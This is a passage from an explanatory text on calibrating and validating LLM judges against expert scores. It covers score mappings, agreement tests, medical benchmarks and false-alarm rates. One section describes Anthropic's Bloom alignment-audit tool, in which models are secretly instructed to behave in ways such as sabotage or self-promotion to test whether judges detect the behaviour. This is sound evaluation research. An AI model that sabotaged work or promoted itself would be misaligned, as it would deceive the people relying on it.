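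A model can reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared people's and models' verdicts on ethical questions. In one case about a toll booth, the people and all the models rejected an excuse, but most people rejected it as irrelevant to the person's duty, while every model classified the case as morally wrong. Claude and Gemini agreed with people's verdicts about equally often, but Gemini's reasons differed from people's reasons much more than Claude's did.

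When both the judge's verdict and its reason match the expert's, as Netflix's method requires, there is stronger evidence that the judge is applying the expert's criteria. But the model generates the stated reason as text, and something else may have determined the verdict. For example, a judge could write "no emergency warning" about an answer it would have failed anyway for being short.

Developers can test this by editing answers. If the judge failed an answer for lacking an emergency warning, they can add the warning and change nothing else, and the verdict on that criterion should change to a pass. If they instead make the original answer longer or more polished without adding the warning, it should still fail. If the judge passes such tests on many answers, developers have good grounds to trust its stated reasons for that criterion, even if it doesn't reach its verdicts the way a doctor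 would.

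## Fitting the judge's scores to the experts' scale

Even with revised instructions, a judge may rank answers correctly but give them the wrong scores. For example, a rubric may describe a 3 as having "some gaps" and a 4 as having "minor gaps", and the judge may set the boundary between them higher or lower than the doctors do. If it does so consistently, developers can leave the judge unchanged and convert its scores with a score mapping fitted on the development items.

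### A linear adjustment

The simplest mapping multiplies the judge's score by one number and adds another. Suppose the judge scores answers out of 10 and the doctors score them out of 5:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Doctors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The straight line with the smallest squared error is

predicted score = 1.4 × judge's score − 7.5

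An 8 from the judge becomes 3.7, which rounds to 4, and a 6 becomes 0.9, which rounds to 1. The judge used only a narrow part of its scale, and the mapping stretches that part over the doctors' whole scale.

A mapping like this changes the scores but not their order. In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fitted a rising curve to GPT-4.1's overall scores for news summaries. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight, fell from 1.46 to 0.52 points, while the rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.60.

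Accurate averages are weak evidence that a judge's mapped scores are useful. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI responses. After mapping, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Developers could still estimate the overall share of acceptable responses to within 0.1 percentage points by fitting the mapping directly to that share, but a constant fitted to the workers' ratings did about as well without the judge.

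Developers also have to fit the mapping to the quantity they plan to report. When the researchers fitted it to average ratings and then counted the responses above a pass mark, their estimate of the share of acceptable responses was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. A weak judge's mapped scores cluster around the average, so if the average is above the pass mark, nearly every response passes.

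### Ridge regression and quantile matching

RULERS, which turns a rubric into a locked checklist, uses a more complex, two-step mapping. The first step combines several features of each text into one score. For student essays, Hong and colleagues used eight features: the four dimension scores, the logarithm of the essay's length, the judge's confidence, its uncertainty, and whether there was a tie. They also included the square of each feature and the product of every pair, for a total of 44 terms.

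An ordinary regression with 44 terms could fit 50 human scores almost perfectly by chance. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ(*yᵢ* − *zᵢ*)² + 2.5 Σ*wⱼ*²

where *yᵢ* is the human score for essay *i* and *zᵢ* is the predicted score. A term gets a large weight only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset the penalty.

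Ridge scores tend to cluster around the average, so the second step, quantile matching, spreads them out to match the human scores:

*ŷ* = round(*F*ᵧ⁻¹(*F*_z(*z*)))

*F*_z(*z*) is the share of texts in the annotation set with a ridge score of *z* or lower, and *F*ᵧ⁻¹ finds the human score at the same point in the human ranking. Suppose an annotation set has five answers, and developers sort the ridge scores and the doctors' scores separately:

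| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge score | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Doctors' score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A new answer with a ridge score of 3.3 matches the fourth-lowest score, so it gets a 4. Rounding would have given it and most of the others a 3. RULERS interpolates for scores between two columns.

Quantile matching pairs scores by their position in two sorted lists, but the answer with the fourth-lowest ridge score may not be the one the doctors scored fourth-lowest. Even random ridge scores would produce the right mix of 1s to 5s, so a close match between the two distributions doesn't show that individual scores are correct.

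When Hong and colleagues removed quantile matching but kept the ridge regression, agreement fell from 0.614 to 0.504 on WebNLG's short texts based on data. It also fell on ASAP 2.0 essays, from 0.708 to 0.657, but that difference was within the standard error.

### How much the mapping contributes

A score mapping could explain most of RULERS's advantage, so Hong and colleagues also tested direct scoring, in which GPT-4o-mini gives one overall score, with and without a mapping. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa when the mapping is fitted on 200 human-scored texts.

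| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring with mapping | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| DREsS (learners' essays) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG (texts from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The mapping accounts for about a third of the gap between direct scoring and RULERS on the two essay datasets, and for slightly more than half on the other two.

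The checklist and quotations may not explain all of the remaining gap. The mapping for direct scoring used only the judge's overall score, while RULERS's mapping also used the essay's length. Human graders often give longer essays higher marks, so length alone could have improved the predictions. Hong and colleagues didn't test RULERS without essay length in the mapping.

A mapping can also make scores worse. When GPT-4o-mini scored each dimension of the ASAP 2.0 essays separately, agreement fell from 0.557 to 0.496 after mapping. That method already adjusts its scores to the scale, which may have left little for the mapping to correct.

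The number of labels matters more for RULERS than for direct scoring:

| Human-scored texts | ASAP 2.0, direct | ASAP 2.0, RULERS | SummHF, direct | SummHF, RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.541 | 0.693 | 0.362 | 0.281 |
| 100 | 0.541 | 0.702 | 0.374 | 0.339 |
| 150 | 0.541 | 0.707 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| 200 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

Direct scoring gained almost nothing from more labels, since 50 were enough to fit a mapping from a single score. On summaries, it did better than RULERS with 100 labels by 0.035, which is close to the standard error of about 0.03. On essays, RULERS did much better even with 50 labels.

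### Combining answers to several questions

The idea of predicting experts' scores from a judge's answers on several dimensions goes back to *LLM-Rubric*, which Microsoft researchers first published in 2024. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict how satisfied people would be with conversations between users and an IT help assistant. Their rubric had nine questions: eight about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and one about overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4.

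GPT-3.5 answered each question in a separate prompt. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to every option, not just its answer. For the question about conciseness, for example, it might give 10% to a score of 1, 20% to 2, 60% to 3 and 10% to 4. This shows when the model rated two scores as about equally likely.

A small neural network then predicted what a particular annotator would say. Its first layer computes

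*h* = *σ*((*W* + *Wₐ*)*x*)

where *x* is the list of probabilities and *σ* is a standard nonlinear function. The weights *W* are the same for everyone, while *Wₐ* adjusts them for annotator *a*. If one doctor cares more about citations than the others, that doctor's *Wₐ* can reflect it. Later layers have the same structure, and the network outputs a probability for each score the annotator might give.

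The researchers trained the network on 741 sets of ratings that 24 annotators gave to 250 synthetic conversations, usually three sets per conversation. They then tested it on 223 conversations that 13 of the same annotators had held with the assistant.

| Prediction of satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same average score for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
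| GPT-3.5's satisfaction answer, mapped | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, mapped | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The eight extra questions clearly helped, but the error of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with the correlation. The mismatch is clearest on the synthetic conversations, where the error was 0.396 and the correlation 0.401. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.82, as the error from predicting the average suggests, then with a correlation of 0.401 the error should be at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.401²) = 0.75. The correlation is probably more reliable than the error, because Kola and colleagues later got a similar correlation (0.31) with the same method.

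Removing the annotator-specific weights lowered the correlation on the real conversations from 0.35 to 0.20. A hospital could use such weights to predict each doctor's score and see where the doctors would disagree. However, the network can't learn a new doctor's preferences until that doctor has scored some answers, and annotators in the study rated an average of about 31 conversations each.

### Getting all the scores in one call

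LLM-Rubric needs nine calls per conversation and relies on answer probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. Kola and colleagues designed SAJA to avoid both problems. The judge scores all the dimensions in one prompt, and a small model, such as a random forest, turns those scores into a predicted human score. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data with rules such as "accuracy is at least 4".

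On the news summaries, using several dimensions instead of one overall score raised the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.74 and cut the error from 0.52 to 0.42. Unlike an order-preserving curve, this mapping can change the summaries' order, for example if the human graders give accuracy more weight than the judge's overall score does. It also helped a weaker judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, whose rank correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.70, above GPT-4.1's unmapped 0.60.

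SAJA did less well elsewhere. On LLM-Rubric's conversations, it classified 61% correctly as good or bad, while the unmapped judge got 65% right. On pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, SAJA raised accuracy from 78% to 86%, but needed many labels. Kola and colleagues measured how well SAJA separated the two possible verdicts using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.46 with a fifth of the labels (roughly 400 to 500 pairs), 0.75 with half, and 0.82 with all of them. A mapping from a single score reached 0.88.

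On LLM-Rubric's data, the rank correlation was 0.37 when the mapping used the judge's full probabilities for each question and 0.28 when it used only the most likely score. Adding the second most likely score raised it to 0.36. If the provider hides the probabilities, developers could therefore ask the judge for its first and second choices.

Kola and colleagues estimate that judging a million 500-token texts would cost $2,340 with SAJA and $11,340 with LLM-Rubric. SAJA costs less because its judge reads each text only once.

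### Modelling the gap between judges and people

A mapping can also show how a judge's preferences differ from people's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical model, Bridge, for this purpose. It assumes that people's ratings depend on a hidden quality score *H*, and that the judge's hidden score is

*J* = *βH* + *γX*

where *X* is a feature such as the answer's length. If *γ* is negative, the judge scores longer answers lower than people would. Rearranging the equation gives the corrected score:

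*H* = (*J* − *γX*)/*β*

Suppose *J* is 2.0 for an answer one standard deviation longer than average. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = −0.4, the corrected score *H* is 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4. Bridge then converts *H* into probabilities for each rating, using cutoffs fitted to the human labels. It estimates *J* from the probabilities the judge gives to each score, or from repeated runs if the judge reasons before answering.

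The researchers tested six judges on BigGen Bench, which has ratings from 1 to 5, and Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two answers. They used 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human labels to fit a version that leaves out features such as length. On average across the judges, this version was more accurate than the unadjusted judges, and its probabilities were closer to how often people gave each rating.

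In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, putting up to 80 labelled examples in the prompt helped much less than Bridge did. Mukherjee and colleagues found that exemplars beat rescaling, but they measured correlation, while Maia Polo and colleagues measured whether the judge predicted the right rating.

The researchers used the full datasets to estimate which answer features judges and people scored differently. All six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, after accounting for the other features. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold text. A judge may favour longer answers but less strongly than people do, so removing its preference for length could reduce its agreement with people.

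These are associations, and something related to length could be the real cause. Finding such gaps takes far more labels than correcting the scale. With a tenth of the BigGen Bench data (nearly 280 ratings), the method found only 14% of the gaps it found with all the data, and with half the data it found 60%.

### Overfitting and changed conditions

A mapping overfits when it learns coincidences in the annotation set. If the three longest answers happen to be the doctors' favourites, a flexible model may start giving longer answers higher scores. More labels make such coincidences less likely, so the best mapping depends on the number of labels. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a linear correction fitted on 100 labels matched a flexible neural model's average error and reproduced the distribution of scores better. With 1,500 labels, the neural model was better on every measure.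 *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that simple ways of combining several judges' scores often captured most of the useful information on real benchmarks.

With 45 development items, the medical team should probably fit only a straight line. They can use cross-validation to compare it with a more complex mapping. They would divide the items into five groups, fit each mapping on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set.

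A mapping can also fail when the mix of good and bad answers changes. In the 50-answer example, the doctors failed 10 of the 13 answers that the judge failed, so a mapping would give an answer the judge fails a 77% chance of being unacceptable. If only 5% of answers in real use were unacceptable and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the true chance would be about 25%. Developers who add bad answers to the annotation set therefore need to reweight them when fitting the mapping. A change to the judge, prompt or rubric also requires refitting the mapping.

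### Training the judge instead

With enough labels, developers can change the judge itself. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, did this with soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model converts each word fragment in a prompt into a list of numbers. The researchers added 32 extra lists, which don't correspond to any words, to the start of the prompt and adjusted their numbers to make the model's scores match people's.

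The researchers trained judges on 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots and tested them on another 1,941. People had scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Tuning improved all four models on all three dimensions. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, Krippendorff's alpha on bias rose from −0.762 to 0.746. The tuned 9-billion-parameter version agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. These results are slightly optimistic because the researchers tried two ways of starting the training and reported the one that did better on the test set.

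Some of the untuned judges had failed in ways that can be fixed without training. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to apply the toxicity scale partly in reverse, and flipping its scores raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. Giving it the annotators' full guidelines instead of a short rubric raised alpha to 0.644.

In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) changed the model's behaviour more directly by fine-tuning it, training additional weights inside the model. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 97 questions about Singapore's prison service, each with seven AI-written answers that experts had scored on six criteria. The fine-tuned judge reached an alpha of 0.577, compared with 0.246 for the best GPT model.

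With so few questions, the small model easily overfitted. To counter this, Wang and Lee reworded the prompt, shuffled its parts and hid random word fragments during training. Without these changes, alpha was at most 0.438. But they made the altered copies before dividing the data into training and test sets, so versions of the same answer may have ended up in both, and the 0.577 is probably too high.

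Neither study gave the GPT models a score mapping fitted on the same labels, so it isn't clear that training was better than mapping. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) points out that mapping leaves the judge's weights unchanged, so developers can reuse the judge as a fixed measuring instrument. Training makes more sense when a team has thousands of labels or must run a small judge on its own computers for privacy.

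### What becomes harder to inspect

Doctors can check a linear mapping by reading its weights, and they can object if safety counts for almost nothing. This is hard to do with 44 terms or a random forest, and harder still with a soft prompt. Janusko and colleagues' larger Qwen model scored replies about as well without the written rubric, using only the soft prompt's 32 lists of numbers, which no expert could read or approve as a standard.

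A mapping can also weaken the rubric's rules. If clear answers are usually safe in the annotation set, clarity may offset a missing emergency warning in the mapped score. Developers should therefore apply the mandatory criteria separately, after the mapping.

### What a mapping can't recover

If a judge gives two answers identical outputs, a mapping must give them identical scores. In the 50-answer example, the judge passed 37 answers, seven of which the doctors failed. A mapping based only on these verdicts can reflect that the judge's passes are right about 81% of the time, but it can't identify the seven that are wrong. If the judge also reports scores for each dimension, the mapping may be able to use them to separate some of those seven from the correct passes.

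When Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the annotators' answers to the eight detailed questions, along with GPT-3.5's, the correlation with satisfaction rose from 0.35 to 0.72. So the rubric's questions covered much of what was needed to predict satisfaction, but GPT-3.5 often answered them differently from the annotators. Its answers about redundancy, conciseness and efficiency were almost uncorrelated with theirs.

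Training might help a judge detect more, although Janusko and colleagues couldn't tell whether their soft prompts added information or only made better use of information the model already had. If the medical judge keeps overlooking emergency warnings, the developers could ask about them in a separate call, add an exemplar that fails for this reason, or try a stronger model, then refit the mapping.

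## Testing the judge on held-out expert scores

Once the developers have finished the judge's prompt, exemplars and score mapping, they run it on the held-out set. Before the judge stands in for the doctors, it should meet four conditions:

- It agrees with the doctors on each dimension separately.
- It rarely passes unacceptable answers and rarely fails acceptable ones.
- It gives the same verdicts when the developers run it again.
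- It agrees with the doctors about as well as they agree with each other.

The developers should set the pass marks before they see any results, because they may be tempted to lower a mark that the judge has just missed. *EvidenceAgentBench* takes this precaution in its planned validation by fixing the sample of 52 answers and the analysis before any physician grades the answers.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, excludes any judge whose verdicts agree on less than 90% of items across three gradings. At exactly 90%, a judge's verdicts would still vary on five of 50 items.

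### How an overall figure hides a failing dimension

Suppose the doctors and the judge each pass or fail the 50 held-out answers on three dimensions:

| Dimension | Both pass | Both fail | Judge alone passes | Doctors alone pass | Kappa | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 38 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Clarity | 35 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Safety | 40 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
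| All 150 verdicts | 113 | 22 | 10 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The judge passed six of the eight answers that the doctors considered unsafe, despite a respectable overall kappa of 0.68. Eight answers are too few to measure specificity precisely, but even the upper limit of the 95% interval (0.03 to 0.65) is too low for the judge to be ready to assess safety. The developers could use it for accuracy and clarity while the doctors continue to score safety.

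Real results vary in the same way, though usually less sharply. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, the judge's overall kappa with a panel of experts was 0.787. It was 1.000 for questions about health data but 0.657 for explanations.

### Why a fixed kappa threshold is a weak test

Google's guide asks experts to reach a kappa of 0.61 with each other, but the same threshold may not suit a judge, because kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. The judge in the 50-answer example would have a lower kappa if unacceptable answers were rarer.

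Many medical benchmarks therefore report macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + disagreements)

where the matches are the answers to which both the judge and the experts gave that verdict. In the 50-answer example, F1 is 60/(60 + 10) = 0.86 for passes and 20/(20 + 10) = 0.67 for fails, so macro-F1 is their average, 0.76. A judge that passed everything would score only 0.40. Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of answers, however, and it doesn't show which way the errors run.

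A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how well experts agree. In *JHealthBench-L*, the kappa between two physicians was 0.512 on 911 items. A threshold of 0.61 would require a judge to agree with one physician more than the other physician did. The same threshold could be too low on an easier dimension. If the kappa between two experts is 0.80, a judge that reaches only 0.61 is a poor substitute for either expert.

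### HealthBench's check against physicians

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria. A criterion has positive points for something a good answer should do or negative points for something it should avoid. Dhole explains that an answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. An answer that earned 14 of 20 points but lost 6 for unsafe advice would score 8/20, or 0.40.

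GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have had a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

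*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI health summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded responses and got almost the same result, 0.707. It then used GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 HealthBench criteria, 85% of which physicians had written for a particular conversation. OpenAI's check covers only the shared criteria, so it doesn't directly test how well GPT-4.1 applies the rest.

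The Japanese version found a small gap between judges and physicians. On 52 cases that overlap with OpenAI's check, the judges had a macro-F1 of 0.667–0.674 in English, compared with 0.728 between physicians. On a new set of 77 cases, every judge tested was stricter than the physicians' agreed verdicts.

Comparing a judge with those agreed verdicts can favour the judge. The two original physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the agreed verdicts, but only 0.756 against each other. An agreed verdict leaves out some of each physician's quirks, so it is easier to match than another physician's verdict. A judge that scores 0.76 against agreed verdicts therefore hasn't necessarily performed as well as a physician.

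A fairer method is to score each physician against the others. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians grade 159 answers. It compared each physician's grades with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The judge was acceptable if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included their average. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, making it easier for a poor judge to pass.

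OpenAI has since released *HealthBench Professional*, which covers tasks clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. This process may make the criteria less ambiguous, but a judge that applies them still needs its own check against physicians' judgments.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with humans into a yes-or-no decision. Their test compares the judge with each person in turn:

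1. At least three people and the judge score the same items.
2. The researchers leave one person out. For each item, they measure how closely the judge matches the remaining people, and how closely the excluded person does. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the excluded person (*ρ*ⱼ), and the share on which the excluded person is at least as close as the judge (*ρ*ₚ). Ties count towards both.
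4. The judge wins against that person if *ρ*ⱼ is significantly greater than *ρ*ₚ − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The allowance is largest for experts because replacing them with a judge saves the most money and effort.

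Suppose three doctors and the judge each pass or fail the 50 held-out answers:

| Doctor left out | Judge closer | Doctor closer | Tied | *ρ*ⱼ | *ρ*ₚ | p-value with *ε* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 35 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.004 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.013 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 42 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.074 |

After the correction, the judge wins against A and B but not C. Its winning rate is 2/3, so it passes. The judge was slightly further from the other doctors than B was, but the allowance made up for that. With an allowance of 0.1, it would win against nobody and fail. Calderon and colleagues found in real data that nearly every model passed with allowances above 0.3 and nearly every one failed below 0.05. A team should therefore justify its allowance in advance, and in medicine the harm from mistakes may be a reason to choose a small one.

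The judge in this example also contradicted all three doctors on seven answers. The same seven appear in every row because, with three doctors and only two possible verdicts, an excluded doctor can be closer to the other two than the judge is only when all three disagree with the judge. The judge would still pass the test if all seven were dangerous answers that it had approved, so developers also need to check specificity.

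### Data requirements and results

The test needs at least 30 items for its usual statistics to be valid. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were generally enough with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. Each annotator also has to score enough items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated only ten pairs of texts, so the winning rate was uninformative. For the medical assistant, three doctors would each have to score all 50 held-out answers, which triples the work. If only one expert is available, developers can recruit less qualified people and test whether the judge matches the expert better than those people do.

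Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. At least one model passed the test on nine of them with some form of prompting. Without examples or other additions to the prompt, no model passed the test on the summaries in SummEval or the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench.

The results also varied between dimensions of the same task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features related to colour, but the models struggled with shape. On emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, and every model failed on four of the other nine dimensions.

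On SummEval, the weak model Mistral had the best average *ρ*ⱼ, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. The annotators had given 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral also gave most of them top scores, so it often matched the annotators without being good at telling summaries apart.

### When different people score different items

Hospitals may not be able to get the same three doctors to score every answer. The follow-up test by Omar and colleagues, which swaps one of three human labels for the judge's, lets the labels come from different people each time. By default, the largest acceptable drop in agreement is

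0.1 × (1 − agreement among the people)

The more closely people agree, the less the judge may lower their agreement. Two of the test's datasets show why this works better than a fixed threshold:

| Dataset | Agreement among people | Agreement with the judge included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 0.77–0.79 | All judges passed |
| Image captions (Flickr8k) | 0.87 | 0.64–0.85 | All judges failed |

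A fixed threshold of 0.80 would have rejected every judge on the reviews, where the judges improved agreement, and accepted several on the captions, where they reduced agreement.

One set of images had correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could also check the test against those. They tried 45 combinations of models and prompts. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. On most datasets, a judge that would pass with 300 items could also pass with about 100.

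A judge's agreement with people means little when those people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass the test once agreement among people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when that agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues was below 0.2 on some dimensions, although it was calculated with a different measure.

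### Checking the judge in an alignment audit

AI companies also use LLM judges to look for harmful tendencies in their models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that generates test conversations about a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the main result is the share that score at least 7.

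After finishing the judge's instructions, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared the scores from 11 judge models with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus agreed with people most consistently on low scores (1–3) and high scores (7–10). This is useful when the main result depends on a threshold, though transcripts close to 7 are the most likely to end up on the wrong side of it.

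Gupta and colleagues had refined the instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave the two models an advantage over the other judges. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.86 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts, so a judge could be unable to detect one behaviour and still have a high overall correlation.

The researchers tested stability by having judges score the same transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores, especially Sonnet 4's, almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied much more.

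They also tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour they had planted. They instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways and hid the instructions from the judge. In nine of the ten cases, Bloom found clearly more of the behaviour in the instructed model than in the same model without the instructions. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This kind of test requires no expert scores for individual transcripts, but it only shows that the system can detect a difference between two models, not that each score is right.

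### Why rare failures lead to false alarms

In the 50-answer example, 77% of the answers the judge failed were truly unacceptable (its precision). But unacceptable answers were common in that set.

Now suppose that only 1% of answers are unacceptable in real use. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it would give these results on 10,000 answers:

| | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Total |
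|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 59 | 900 | 959 |
| Judge passes | 41 | 9,000 | 9,041 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 59 of the 959 flags, or 6%, would be correct, so doctors would have to read about 16 flagged answers to find each real failure. The estimated failure rate would also be nearly 10% unless the developers corrected for the judge's errors.

In general,

precision = *b* × specificity / (*b* × specificity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − sensitivity))

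where *b* is the share of answers that are unacceptable. Even a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% would have a precision of only 50% when 1% of answers are unacceptable, and 9% when 0.1% are. When failures are this rare, developers can raise precision much more by reducing false alarms than by catching a few more failures.

### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools are used by millions of teachers. The company has 21 LLM judges, or "evaluators", each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or praising work too much. Analysts review the flags and decide whether to change the product. A separate system moderates live conversations.

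When a second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from a six-month period, it confirmed only 6% of them. In one case, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products hadn't become less accurate.

The team made three kinds of changes:

- **Panels:** For most evaluators, the same judge now grades a response up to five times, and the response is flagged only if it fails every time.
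- **Models:** The team chose a judge model for each evaluator, for example GPT-5.4 for checking mathematics and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most judgements about tone.
- **Rubrics:** Many rubrics now require a clearer or more serious failure. The old rubric for excessive praise flagged three compliments close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work. Under the new one, the praise must be unmistakably excessive and dominate the response.

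Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases. They also wrote 570 cases with obvious, severe failures, because a judge could avoid false alarms by never flagging anything. They rejected one version of the student-safety rubric because it passed a response that answered a student's academic question but ignored the message "everything is falling apart".

| | Before | After |
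|---|---|---|
| Flags on the test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by evaluator | 73–100% | 100% |

The 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on the test cases, and fewer than 0.1% were confirmed failures. If just 1% of the verdicts were false alarms, there would be about 520 of them, more than ten times the number of confirmed failures.

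The rubrics probably made the most difference, according to the team's records. For three evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40%. Nearly all the false alarms would have disappeared if they had been independent from run to run, so the judge must have repeated many of the same mistakes.

The improvement in precision is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team had no held-out set and chose its settings using the test cases. It checked the earlier flags with both fixed rules and human review, but checked all the later ones by hand. Nobody labelled the responses the judges passed, so the number of missed failures is unknown. The severe cases were deliberately obvious. One evaluator had only 12 of them, so its true catch rate could be as low as 73.5%.

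Requiring several runs to agree can also hide real failures. If a judge catches a subtle failure on 90% of runs and its errors are independent, all five runs will catch it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because their system only helps analysts find products to improve, and they warn against using the same rule for live moderation.

A medical team could use such a panel to review past answers. If the judge decides which answers reach patients, it would be safer to instead hold back any answer that fails a mandatory criterion on even one run. The team also shouldn't require a safety failure to dominate the answer before it counts, since one dangerous sentence can harm a patient. MagicSchool added that requirement to six evaluators, none of them in its most critical category.

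## Correcting reported results for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge from the 50-answer example grades 1,000 new answers that no doctor has read, and passes 600 of them. Reporting that 60% are acceptable would be wrong, because the judge passes some bad answers and fails some good ones, and these mistakes rarely cancel out. Developers can estimate the true rate using the doctors' 50 labels, which show how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

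### Why the raw pass rate is biased

The judge's passes include acceptable answers and unacceptable ones that it let through. If *θ* is the true share of acceptable answers, the expected pass rate is

*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.59, the judge passes 91% of acceptable answers and 41% of unacceptable ones.

| Truly acceptable | Expected pass rate |
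|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 40% | 61% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 100% | 91% |

The raw pass rate is too high for a poor assistant and slightly too low for an excellent one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the point where the bias changes direction, which is 82% for this judge. The raw rate also understates improvement. If an assistant improved from 40% to 60% acceptable answers, its raw pass rate would rise by only 10 points.

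### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

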